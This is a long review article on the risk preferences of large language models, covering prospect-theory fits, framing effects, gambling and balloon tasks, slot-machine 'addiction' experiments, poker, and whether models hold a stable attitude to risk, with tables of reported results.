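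Prospect theory can fit a model's choices well even when the model shows almost no loss aversion. It described the choices of eight of the nine models better than the alternatives did. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick, whose choices no equation fitted well. Five of the eight (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano) gambled at least 94% of the time when gambling had the higher expected value. The other three were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. But when the expected values were equal, most models preferred the sure amount, and prospect theory can capture that preference while expected value can't.

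Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each win or loss would feel. When the models rated one amount at a time, eight of the nine gave stronger ratings to gains than to equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may learn this from text, where positive words outnumber negative ones. If so, learning from language does not automatically give a model human attitudes to loss.

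### Framing in November 2026

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports the largest recent framing effects. Each of its four scenarios put 600 people, 600 hectares, 600 pieces of equipment or $600,000 at risk. The safe option saved a third for certain, and the risky option saved everything or nothing. One version of each scenario described what would be saved, and the other described what would be lost. In some runs, the model could first read up to four of seven cards with more details about the options. The gap is the drop in safe choices, in percentage points, from gain wording to loss wording.

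| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap without cards | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

All six effects are in the direction prospect theory predicts. But paraphrasing the original scenarios, while keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording, changed the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Prospect theory has no variable for such differences in phrasing. The smaller gaps with cards are also hard to interpret, because most of the details on the cards counted against the risky option. Those details may have given the models reasons to choose the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording.

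Even the classic wordings may not be exactly equivalent. Payne cites Mandel, who found that framing effects in the disease problem largely disappear once researchers account for how people interpret the numbers. For example, a reader could take "200 people are saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the safe option better in that version. Chandramouli and Gernand raise a similar concern about their own outbreak scenario. When they left that scenario out, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had gaps of three points or less with cards.

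They also surveyed 198 students. When students had opened at most one card, they made the safe choice in 69% of decisions under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. The topics differed between the two wordings and the gain scenarios always came first, so this gap is not a reliable benchmark for the models.

### Ties, quick answers and wording

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the choices that researchers offered. A model that calculates expected values can clearly identify the better option in Ge and colleagues' gambles. In Payne's scenarios, the options have equal expected values, so the model has only the story to base its choice on. This would explain why the championship scenario strongly affected o3, a reasoning model, when irrelevant details hardly affected the reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' experiment. Two of Chandramouli and Gernand's four scenarios also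 offered options with equal expected values.

How a model answers also matters. Chandramouli and Gernand made all six models reply with a single letter and switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking, so the gaps they found are weak evidence about reasoning models. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also required a single-token answer when they asked twelve models to choose between investments. Every model was risk averse, to different degrees. Moving an investment to another place in the list could change how strongly a model preferred it, as could adding a third investment plainly worse than one already there.

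Instructions can make a model more cautious. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and o1-mini play the parts of survey respondents from Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. Both models were more risk averse than the real respondents, though o1-mini was closer to them. The English prompt told the models to weigh "the expected income with the potential risks", which may have drawn their attention to the risks. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, prompts in Chinese gave less accurate results than prompts in English.

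These studies' results are more consistent on risk aversion than on loss aversion. Models that answer quickly, or that face a tie, usually lean towards the safe option. This could come from a habit of picking whatever looks certain rather than from how they value money. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) allowed for such a habit by adding terms to prospect theory that make gambling more or less likely regardless of the amounts at stake. This version fitted the models' choices better than ordinary prospect theory.

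### When different parameters describe the same choices

Researchers can also reach different conclusions because their data do not determine the parameters precisely. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the same human choices, and both fitted about equally well. One had a parameter for loss aversion, and the other instead allowed choices to be more or less consistent for losses than for gains. In the first, α was 0.04 and γ was 0.13, which would mean extreme risk aversion and severely distorted probabilities. In the second, they were 0.87 and 0.79, close to the values for most of the language models.

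The cause is the same cancellation as in the worked example. When every outcome is a loss, λ and the inverse temperature β, which sets how strictly choices follow values, both multiply the value of each option, so only their product affects the choice. A λ of 2 with a β of 1 predicts the same choices as a λ of 1 with a β of 2. None of Ge and colleagues' gambles mixed gains with losses.

Three pairs of gambles are also too few to measure attitudes to risk precisely. For GPT-5.1, the fitted α was 0.87 and the fitted γ was 0.81, which suggests mild risk aversion and some distortion of probabilities. For the reasoning version of OLMo 3, they were 1.33 and 1.16, which suggests the opposite. But both sets of values predict a choice of the option with the higher expected payoff in all three pairs, as do an α and a γ of exactly 1. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the parameters as precise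 estimates.

The same problem affects the main evidence against prospect theory. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, fitted the theory to seven models and concluded that it does not describe them consistently. It failed their test of fit for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Among the models for which it passed, the loss-aversion parameter λ ranged from 0.01 for Qwen2.5-7B to 4 for GPT-5 mini, and was 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fitted parameters also changed when the researchers replaced the numerical odds with words such as "likely".

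Their equation fixed β at 1, so any randomness in the choices affected the estimates of the other parameters. This may partly explain the extreme values of λ. They also told GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step but forbade them to calculate expected values, which is how a reasoning model would normally solve the problem. Their figure for GPT-5 mini therefore reflects its choices under this unusual restriction.

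Marks and Vollberg's estimates are a better guide to loss aversion in models from 2025 and 2026. Each simulated participant faced 30 mixed gambles with varying ratios of gain to loss, so λ had a separate effect on the choices, and the models were free to calculate. But the highest stake was £12 and every gamble was 50:50, so the experiment doesn't show how these models treat large losses or very unlikely ones.

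## Choices when the odds must be learned from outcomes

Outside the laboratory, people rarely know the odds before they choose. They have to learn them from past outcomes, and they can easily miss the unlikely ones. An outcome with a 10% chance on each try has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of never appearing in ten tries, and someone who has never seen it has no reason to allow for it.

### Rare events in small samples

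In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The other half had two buttons, each drawing an outcome from one of the gambles, and could press them as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for real.

Offered an 80% chance of 4 points or a sure 3 points, 36% of the students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who learned from outcomes by pressing buttons. Offered a 10% chance of 32 points or a sure 3, 48% of the first group and 20% of the second took the gamble. In both cases, the students who learned from outcomes chose as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was, which psychologists call underweighting of rare events. Prospect theory predicts the opposite for stated odds, that people give small probabilities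 too much weight.

The students drew only about seven times from each gamble, and 18 of the 25 who sampled the second pair never saw the 32. They may therefore have judged their evidence correctly and just had unlucky samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), who credit this objection to Fox and Hadar, argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error does not fully explain the underweighting. According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, another possible reason is that even people with plenty of experience rely on a few recent cases. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* found that underweighting was weaker when the rare outcome was also extreme.

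A language model can have every past outcome in its prompt, so it doesn't have to rely on a small sample of them. Ge and colleagues studied single choices from a fixed list of outcomes, but a player who chooses repeatedly can also react to each new result.

### Similar averages, different habits

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people on repeated choices. Each player chose between options A and B 100 times and saw the payoffs of both after every choice, so nobody had to explore. An event with a 10% chance came up about ten times, so the results could not be explained by players never having seen it. The models answered with a single letter. In some runs the earlier rounds were part of a continuing chat, and in others each prompt also contained a full record of them.

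The table shows how often the players chose B.

| Task | A pays | B pays | People | Gemini, record | Gemini, chat | GPT, record | GPT, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | 71% | 74% | 85% | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 0 | −1 (90%) or 10 (10%) | 28% | 16% | 14% | 33% | 49% |
| 3 | 6 or 0 | 8 or 0, at the same time as A | 91% | 96% | 67% | 77% | 59% |
| 4 | 6 or 0 | 9 or 0, only when A pays 0 | 65% | 61% | 50% | 53% | 51% |

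People and models mostly chose B in task 1, where it is slightly worse than A on average, and mostly avoided it in task 2, where it is slightly better. Both therefore behaved as if they underweighted the rare event. B is better on average in tasks 3 and 4, and both groups chose it more often in task 3, where its payoff was never lower than A's. On average, the models' choices look fairly similar to people's.

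But most of the models' choices are consistent with picking whichever option paid more in the last round. Averaged over the four tasks, this rule matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the set-up, and 67% of people's. A player following it would underweight rare outcomes without judging any probabilities. In task 1, B pays more than A in 90% of rounds, so the rule picks B 90% of the time, as GPT-4o mini did with the full record.

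The models differed most clearly from people after a rare event. When B lost 10 points in task 1, the models mostly avoided it on the next round and were almost back to normal by the round after. People reacted least three rounds after the loss and then grew more cautious, as if another loss were becoming due. A surprise also made people more likely to change their choice, even to an option that had just lost. Those who had just picked A switched to B 58% of the time after B lost 10 points and 48% after it won 1. None of the models did this. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that people were looking for patterns in the sequence, although it had none.

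Recency, a strong reliance on the last round, does not explain everything the models did. In the chat version of task 2, GPT-4o mini chose B in 49% of rounds, about as often as an indifferent player would, but 92% of its choices matched a rule of staying after a win and switching after anything else. Neither A's 0 nor B's usual −1 is a win, so a player following this rule usually alternates. Gemini with the full record also did very well in task 3, where 96% of its choices matched those of a player comparing long-run averages.

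Other models have shown almost the opposite of recency. When Wang, Ward and Zhang had models choose between two identical planets, the models rarely switched after a round with no gold. But these models saw only the result for the planet they had chosen, while Horowitz and Plonsky's also saw the result for the option they had not chosen. Both experiments required immediate answers, so a reasoning model that worked out the averages first might behave differently from either group.

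### The Iowa Gambling Task

Players must give up large immediate rewards to do well in the Iowa Gambling Task. They draw cards from four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. Decks A and B pay more per card than C and D, but their penalties are large enough to make these decks worse in the long run. Penalties are rarer in B than in A, and rarer in D than in C. Bechara and colleagues introduced the task in 1994 to study people with damage to the front of the brain, who seemed to ignore the later consequences of their choices.

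In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave an 80-round version to 120 people, mostly students, and five models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They changed the wording and the payoffs so that the models could not recall the answer. All five models chose the good decks more often than people did, and all except GPT-4o came close to the UCB algorithm.

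In the last ten rounds, people drew about equally from C and D, while each model favoured one of them. Li and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to how often penalties occur. However, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 favoured C, where penalties are more frequent, and the other three favoured D, so the models did not all avoid frequent penalties. C and D pay equally well in the long run, so favouring either one did not reduce expected winnings.

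A larger study, *Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models do well for the same reasons as skilled people. It compared 1,763 Chinese undergraduates with DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview, three Chinese models from 2024. The researchers simulated 48 players per model without step-by-step reasoning and 48 with it, and gave the decks random three-letter names. Without step-by-step reasoning, both GLM models kept repeating poor choices, and the researchers excluded those games. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-Zero-Preview earned more than the students overall and about as much as the best 48. Excluding the failed games makes the models look better, so this result applies only to models and prompts that could handle the task.

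The researchers then fitted a cognitive model to the choices. The language models were more sensitive than the average student to the size of wins and losses, and about as sensitive as the top 48 students. Their choices followed the estimated values more consistently than either group's did. But both groups of students carried more information forward from earlier outcomes than the language models did.

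Li and colleagues' fitted parameters suggest instead that models rely more than people on accumulated past outcomes. The two studies used different models and equations, so it is unclear whether models or people make better use of past outcomes. Both studies found that the models chose more consistently than people.

The software around a model can also change how it learns. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), the agents improved at different speeds over the first 40 rounds. Improvement was fastest, and closest to the human learning curve, with Reflexion, in which an agent writes down lessons from its failures and reads them later.

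### Bets that follow the odds

Li and colleagues also used the Cambridge Gambling Task, which shows players the odds and mainly measures how much they bet. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player guesses the colour of that box and bets 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their score on the guess. With six red boxes and four blue, red has a 60% chance of being right.

All five models nearly always picked the more common colour, while people sometimes didn't, especially when the split was six to four. But people raised their bets as the odds improved, from about 25% of their score at six to four to much more at nine to one. The models' bets varied much less. O4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% whatever the odds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bet more than 60%, and GPT-4o generally bet less than 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro typically bet less than 30%, although it raised its bets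 noticeably when the odds were best.

Li and colleagues call this lack of adjustment a deficiency and point out that it is a sign of cognitive problems in people. But they also calculate that always betting 95% gives the highest expected score. At six to four, a 95% bet raises the score by 19% on average (0.6 × 1.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 1.19). By this standard, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were close to the best strategy, and they had the highest total scores.

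One loss, however, wipes out 95% of the score. A player who cares more about steady growth than about the average score could use a betting rule called the Kelly criterion, staking 20% at six to four and 80% at nine to one. People's bets were closer to this pattern. The two reasoning models' flat, high bets may therefore reflect a different goal, but GPT-4o's flat, moderate bets fit neither standard.

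### When to stop pumping a balloon

In the balloon task, each pump adds a point but may burst the balloon, which loses all the points from that balloon. A version in *High‐definition transcranial direct current stimulation (HD‐tDCS) of left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* has a burst chance of 1/32 on the first pump, 1/31 on the second and so on, up to certainty on the 32nd. This makes the balloon equally likely to burst on any of the 32 pumps. A player who plans to stop after k pumps succeeds with probability (32 − k)/32, so the expected winnings are

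k × (32 − k)/32.

Planning to stop after 8 pumps earns an average of 6 points, compared with 8 points for 16 pumps and 6 for 24, so the best plan is to stop at 16. At that point, another pump has a 15/16 chance of adding 1 point and a 1/16 chance of losing 16, an average loss of 1/16 of a point.

People are usually too cautious. In a version with 128 pumps, the best stopping point is 64, but young adults typically pump about half that many times, according to *Risky decision-making is associated with residential choice in healthy older adults*. Stopping at 32 still gives three-quarters of the highest expected winnings.

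In CogBench, Coda-Forno and colleagues used three types of balloon, with burst chances that started at 1/8, 1/32 or 1/128. Models had to learn which type was which from the results of earlier balloons. CogBench reports that the seven well-known models compared in early 2024 "either never take any risks at all or always risk everything". A player who never pumps earns nothing, and so does one who pumps every balloon until it bursts, which explains how two versions of LLaMA-2 could have the same score but opposite attitudes to risk.

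The prompt may have contributed to this pattern. In the paper's example, the only information about the current balloon is that it has already burst, so it is unclear whether the models were told how many pumps they had made. If the prompt did not change between pumps, a model at temperature 0 would either never pump or keep pumping until the balloon burst.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) avoids this problem by asking models to state in advance how many pumps they would make. This measures a model's willingness to take an unknown risk, but the model learns nothing from outcomes.

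### Gambling on a losing slot machine

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025; expanded 2026) tested six models on a slot machine that paid three times the bet on 30% of plays. Each bet therefore lost 10% on average, and the best strategy was to stop immediately. The models started each game with $100. In some games every bet was $10, and in others the model could choose any bet from $5 to $100.

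The basic prompt did not include the odds. Lee and colleagues combined it with up to five additions: an instruction to the model to set itself a target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint about a hidden pattern, the payout, and the win rate. Each model played 1,600 games with each type of bet.

They also ran an investment game, in which a model could leave safely or choose among three gambles that all lost money on average. The table shows how often the models went bankrupt and, for the investment game, compares prompts with and without the instruction to set a target.

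| Model | Slot machine, fixed bet | Slot machine, variable bet | Investment, no target | Investment, own target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | 16.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

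The first two columns exaggerate the effect of free choice. With fixed $10 bets, a player needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, but the models stopped after two to nine rounds on average. Lee and colleagues therefore ran fairer comparisons in which the fixed bet equalled the maximum variable bet. With all five additions to the prompt, three models still went bankrupt more often when they could choose their bets, by an average of 7 to 45 percentage points, depending on the maximum. With the basic prompt, two of the three never went bankrupt under either rule.

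In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 2% of games when the program set every bet at $70, and in 5% when the model chose one bet and had to keep it. When it could choose a new bet of up to $70 each round, it went bankrupt in 85% of games. Its average bet was then less than half as large as under the $70 rule, but it played about 16 rounds instead of one. Being able to bet less after a loss seems to have led to bankruptcy by keeping the model in a game it should have left.

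### Chasing losses and targets

Gamblers chase losses when they bet more to win back what they have lost. To measure this, Lee and colleagues tracked how much of its remaining money a model bet. After a single loss, this share rose by an average of 58% with variable bets and 10% with fixed ones. But the share can rise even if the bet stays the same. A player who bets $37 out of $100, loses and bets $37 again has raised the share from 37% to 59%, a relative increase of about 59%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the share as a measure of exposure to risk after a loss.

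In a keyword search of the models' written explanations, words about recovering losses were more common with variable bets in five of the six models, and with the target instruction in all six. Nobody checked the results by hand, and a search for "recover" matches advice against chasing losses as well as attempts to chase them. For example, one passage that the paper presents as loss recovery is from GPT-4.1 mini, which mentions the temptation to raise its bet after three losses and then warns that doing so could use up its funds.

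Telling a model to set a target changes which strategy is best. A model that aims for more than $100 cannot succeed by stopping immediately, and when every bet loses money on average, large bets give the best chance of reaching a distant target. Starting with $100, a single $100 bet on the slot machine has a 30% chance of reaching $300, while repeated $10 bets have only about an 8% chance. The extra bankruptcies in the investment game may therefore come partly from following the instruction. Models also raised their targets during play in roughly a quarter to a third of the games with this instruction. This is harder to attribute to the instruction, because a player with a fixed target would stop on reaching it.

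Lee and colleagues tested whether the models didn't realise that they should stop. They told the models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. With variable bets of up to $70, this cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2%, Gemma 2 9B's from 15% to zero and Llama 3.1 8B's from 82% to 47%. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, even without the warning. Giving only the payout and the win rate helped much less, so the models often failed to work out from those numbers that they should stop.

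### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Lee and colleagues say that "addiction-like" describes only a pattern of behaviour, and they do not claim that models feel craving or withdrawal. Even as a description of behaviour, the word implies too much. Clinicians diagnose gambling disorder when a problem persists over time and causes distress or harm. These models started every game with the same weights and no memory of earlier games, so they could not develop an addiction. The study also had no human players, so it cannot show whether the models gambled more than people would with the same instructions.

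Lee and colleagues changed the size of the bets by altering the internal activity of the two open models. They compared each model's activity on rounds with unusually high and unusually low bets. Adding the difference during play raised the bets, and removing it lowered them. This identifies part of what controls bet size, but it doesn't show that the models gamble compulsively, because any player that varies its bets must have something that controls their size.

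For most of the models, the prompt and the freedom to change bets explain much of the behaviour without invoking addiction. Llama 3.1 8B is the hardest to explain this way, because it lost everything in nearly half of its variable-bet games after being told to stop. With fixed bets and the same warning, it did so in only 7%. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and none of the six was a large reasoning model, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest current systems would gamble.

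## Whether a model has a stable attitude to risk

In the gambling experiments by Lee and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt more often than any other model on the slot machine with variable bets, but was among the least likely to go bankrupt in the investment game. Its behavior in one game was therefore a poor guide to its behavior in the other.

### What a lasting attitude requires

A risky choice is a single event, such as a $70 bet on a losing machine. A fitted risk parameter, like those in prospect theory, summarises many choices in one task. A disposition is a lasting tendency that also shapes the model's choices in new tasks.

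A risk parameter can describe a model's choices on one task well even if the model has no stable attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards chosen values of their risk parameter, and its choices closely matched the targets. This doesn't show whether the same model would be equally cautious in a card game.

Evidence that a model has a stable attitude to risk would have to show that it gives similar answers when a question is repeated or reworded. It would also have to show that different models keep roughly the same order, from most cautious to boldest, across different tasks, and that a model's description of its own attitude to risk matches its choices.

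People meet this standard only in part. *Pure Risk* (2026) cites a large psychological literature that questions whether attitudes to risk are stable across areas of life. According to *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, a large 2017 study by Frey and colleagues found that people's answers to different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but their behaviour in risk tasks agreed only weakly with the questionnaires and from one task to the next.

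### Repeating and rewording a question

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, asked models to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and repeated each question 50 times. From the answers they estimated the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a model treats as equal to the gamble. A value well below 10 means risk aversion. They changed details that should not matter, such as the order of the options. They also tried 37 rewordings and 31 extra sentences, one of which said that a financial adviser would review the answer.

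For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, none of the reported shifts was larger than 0.2 tokens. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent shifted by 0.95 tokens with the order of the options, and by 1.46 depending on whether the questions came together or separately. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures measure variation, so Opus 5 was the least stable.)

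Older models were more cautious. The certainty equivalent of OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The sure amounts went up in whole tokens, so a player who accepts any sure amount of 10 or more has a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5. GPT-5.6 was therefore in effect risk neutral.

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more stable because they are more likely to calculate the expected value and follow it. If so, the objection that a model's choices depend on wording is getting weaker, but the stability comes from arithmetic rather than from an attitude to risk. Models that all maximise expected value also can't be ranked consistently from cautious to bold. A better test of attitude needs tasks in which the model can't simply calculate the answer.

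### Six models and three tasks

In July 2026, Sun, Min and colleagues used three tasks of this kind in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. The player flew a drone across a grid in a hidden wind, decided how urgently a patient needed treatment, or divided money among three investments of low, medium and high volatility. In each task, the player also rated the danger from 0 to 100.

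The researchers sorted the actions into five levels, from cautious (1) to bold (5), and fitted a curve showing the level a player would choose at each danger rating. They used the curve's average height to measure risk attitude. They wanted to distinguish a player who sees little danger from one who sees danger and accepts it.

Each model was given the same situations 30 times to test its consistency within a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's danger ratings varied by 0.2% on average, and at similar ratings it took its usual action 99.7% of the time. Grok 4's ratings varied by 16%, and in the triage task it took its usual action only 66% of the time. Qwen3 Max's ratings varied by 52% in the drone task, although its actions at a given rating were steady.

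For consistency across tasks, they ranked the models from most cautious (1) to boldest (6).

| Model | Triage | Investment | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Without Grok 4, the other five models rank in the same order in all three tasks. Sun and colleagues report this as a Kendall's W of 1.00, on a scale where 0 means no agreement. Including Grok 4 lowers W to 0.62, which is not statistically significant with so few models and tasks. But luck is still a poor explanation for the agreement among the other five. Three random orderings of five models would all match an average of once in 14,400 tries, and being free to drop any one of six models raises the chance only to about one in 2,400.

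The drone results are hard to interpret for Grok 4 and the other models. The score counts moves up or down as cautious corrections for the wind and moves to the right as bold. But moving up or down can't correct for the wind, which pushes the drone sideways, and the goal is on the same row as the start. Those moves do help the drone get around walls, so the score may reflect the route more than the model's attitude to risk. The triage and investment tasks are better evidence, and on those tasks all six models had the same order.

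One hundred people did the same tasks. Their attitudes to risk ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the six models fell within a narrow band. But a sample of six will usually cover a narrower range than a sample of 100, and people had at most 15 minutes per task, so the estimates of their attitudes were probably noisier. Sun and colleagues do not report whether people ranked in the same order, from most to least cautious, on each task, which would have shown whether the models are unusually consistent.

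### Habits of answering

A model can also look consistent because it favours high numbers, or the option labelled B, whatever the question. Psychologists call this a response style, and they detect it with items that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", each rated from 1 to 5. A worrier might answer 4 and 2, but someone who answers 4 to both has shown only a preference for high ratings. Experimenters can do the same in a gambling task by labelling the risky option A in some questions and B in others.

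In spring 2026, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff applied this check to 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026). On a personality questionnaire, response style accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, but 9% to 16% of the differences between people. This could partly be because the models have similar personalities, so response style makes up a larger share of their differences. But the models' response styles were also stronger than people's in absolute terms.

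The researchers then added 24 measures of risk-taking. When nearly all the items pointed the same way, a model's answers agreed well with each other. When half were reversed, the agreement fell to about zero, in both gambling tasks and questionnaires. Proprietary models had weaker response styles than open ones, though still stronger than the average person's.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about the strongest models. Meyer and colleagues ran the risk measures on the proprietary models without reasoning. In one gambling task, the position of the risky option changed when the gambles switched between gains and losses, so a real difference in attitude to losses would have counted as response style.

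A tendency to favour high numbers could explain part of Sun and colleagues' result. If two models take the same action but one rates the danger at 70 and the other at 50, the first counts as bolder on their measure. In the triage task, higher numbers also meant less urgent care, so a model that favours high numbers would look bolder on both scales. Reversing one of the scales would test this, but Sun and colleagues did not reverse any.

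### Poker when the stakes rise

For *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Rong, Huang and colleagues had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em. In this game, two players must make forced bets, called blinds, before each player gets two private cards. The researchers recorded how often each model chose to enter a hand and how often it raised, both before any shared cards appeared.

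At tables with six copies of the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered about 18% to 23% of hands. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% and raised in about 21%. When the six models played one another, four played much the same way as before, but GPT-5.4 became more active and Gemini even more selective.

The researchers then raised the larger blind from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, while each player still started with 1,000. The table shows the average change per step, in percentage points.

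| Model | Hands entered | Hands raised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.75 | −3.06 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.67 | −2.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −3.91 | −2.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.28 | −3.72 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.18 | −0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.26 | −0.12 |

Most models played fewer hands as the stakes rose. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, and Gemini hardly changed. In a separate test, one model started with 500 or 100 chips while its opponents kept their full stacks. Most models became more cautious in this position too, but Gemini again hardly changed.

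Playing fewer hands may not be the safe response. If the smaller blind stays at half the larger one, a player who always folds loses 15 chips every six hands at the lowest level and 300 at the highest. The prompt also told the models to account for "position, pot odds, effective stack", so they may have adjusted partly because they were instructed to. Unlike Sun and colleagues, Rong and colleagues did not ask how the models judged their chances, so GPT-5.4 may have entered more hands because it rated its cards more highly.

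The order of the models held only partly across the two studies. OpenAI's model was the boldest in poker, as it had been in triage and investment. But Claude, which was more cautious than DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen in all three of Sun and colleagues' tasks, entered more poker hands than any of them. The studies used slightly different versions of the models, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model's place in the order depends on which tasks researchers choose.

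### What models say and what they do

Researchers who compare stated attitudes to risk with actual behaviour often use the Columbia Card Task. The player faces 32 cards, knows how many are loss cards, and in one version says in advance how many to turn over. Each gain card adds points, while a loss card ends the round with a penalty.

Suppose there is one loss card, each gain card is worth 10 points, and the loss card wipes out the round's gains and costs a further 100. A player who plans to turn k cards avoids the loss card with probability (32 − k)/32, so the expected score is

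k × (220 − 10k)/32.

Turning 11 cards gives the highest average score, about 38 points. A player who turns five averages 11 points fewer but takes less risk, and one who turns 16 averages eight fewer for a chance at a larger total.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, how they intended to play this game and then had them play it. The correlation between intentions and play was 0.22 when both steps took place in one conversation and 0.12 when they took place in separate conversations. Both are weak compared with the correlation between people's intentions and behaviour, which is typically about 0.47. Broad personality questionnaires predicted almost nothing about the models' behaviour.

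These correlations are within each model, across small changes in its settings and prompt. A fixed attitude to risk would also keep them low, because neither the model's stated intentions nor its play would vary much. But its stated intentions should then have matched closely from one conversation to the next, and for the card task they correlated at only 0.23.

Agreement within one conversation can also come from a form of instruction following. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a strategy tended to adopt it without being told to. The effect was clearest in a test of sycophancy, where the correlation fell from 0.47 within one conversation to about zero across separate conversations. For the card task, the drop was within the margin of error.

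Giving the models one of 30 personas generally made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions. *The Personality Illusion* had already used the card task in 2025, and also found that personas changed what models said about their self-control but not how they played.

Models' self-descriptions failed to match their behaviour, except on long-windedness, even when the questionnaire was written for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 new items on habits such as needless refusals and long-windedness to test whether the existing questionnaires, which psychologists wrote for people, cover the wrong things.

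### Changing a model's internal activity

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026), Kocielnik and a partly different team looked for a cause inside the models. If one internal attitude to risk shapes both what a model says and what it does, changing that attitude should change both.

The team began with pairs of opposite prompts, such as an instruction to take maximum risks and one to be extremely cautious. They ran a model on both and recorded its internal activity at each layer as a long list of numbers. They averaged the differences between the paired lists to get a "direction" for risk. They then had the model answer new questions, once with this direction added to its activity and once with it subtracted, and measured how much the answers changed. For comparison, they did the same with random directions.

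The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. Each gave the number of cards it would turn over in the Columbia Card Task and the number of times it would pump in the balloon task. Each also answered a questionnaire about 30 risky activities and a personality questionnaire that does not mention risk.

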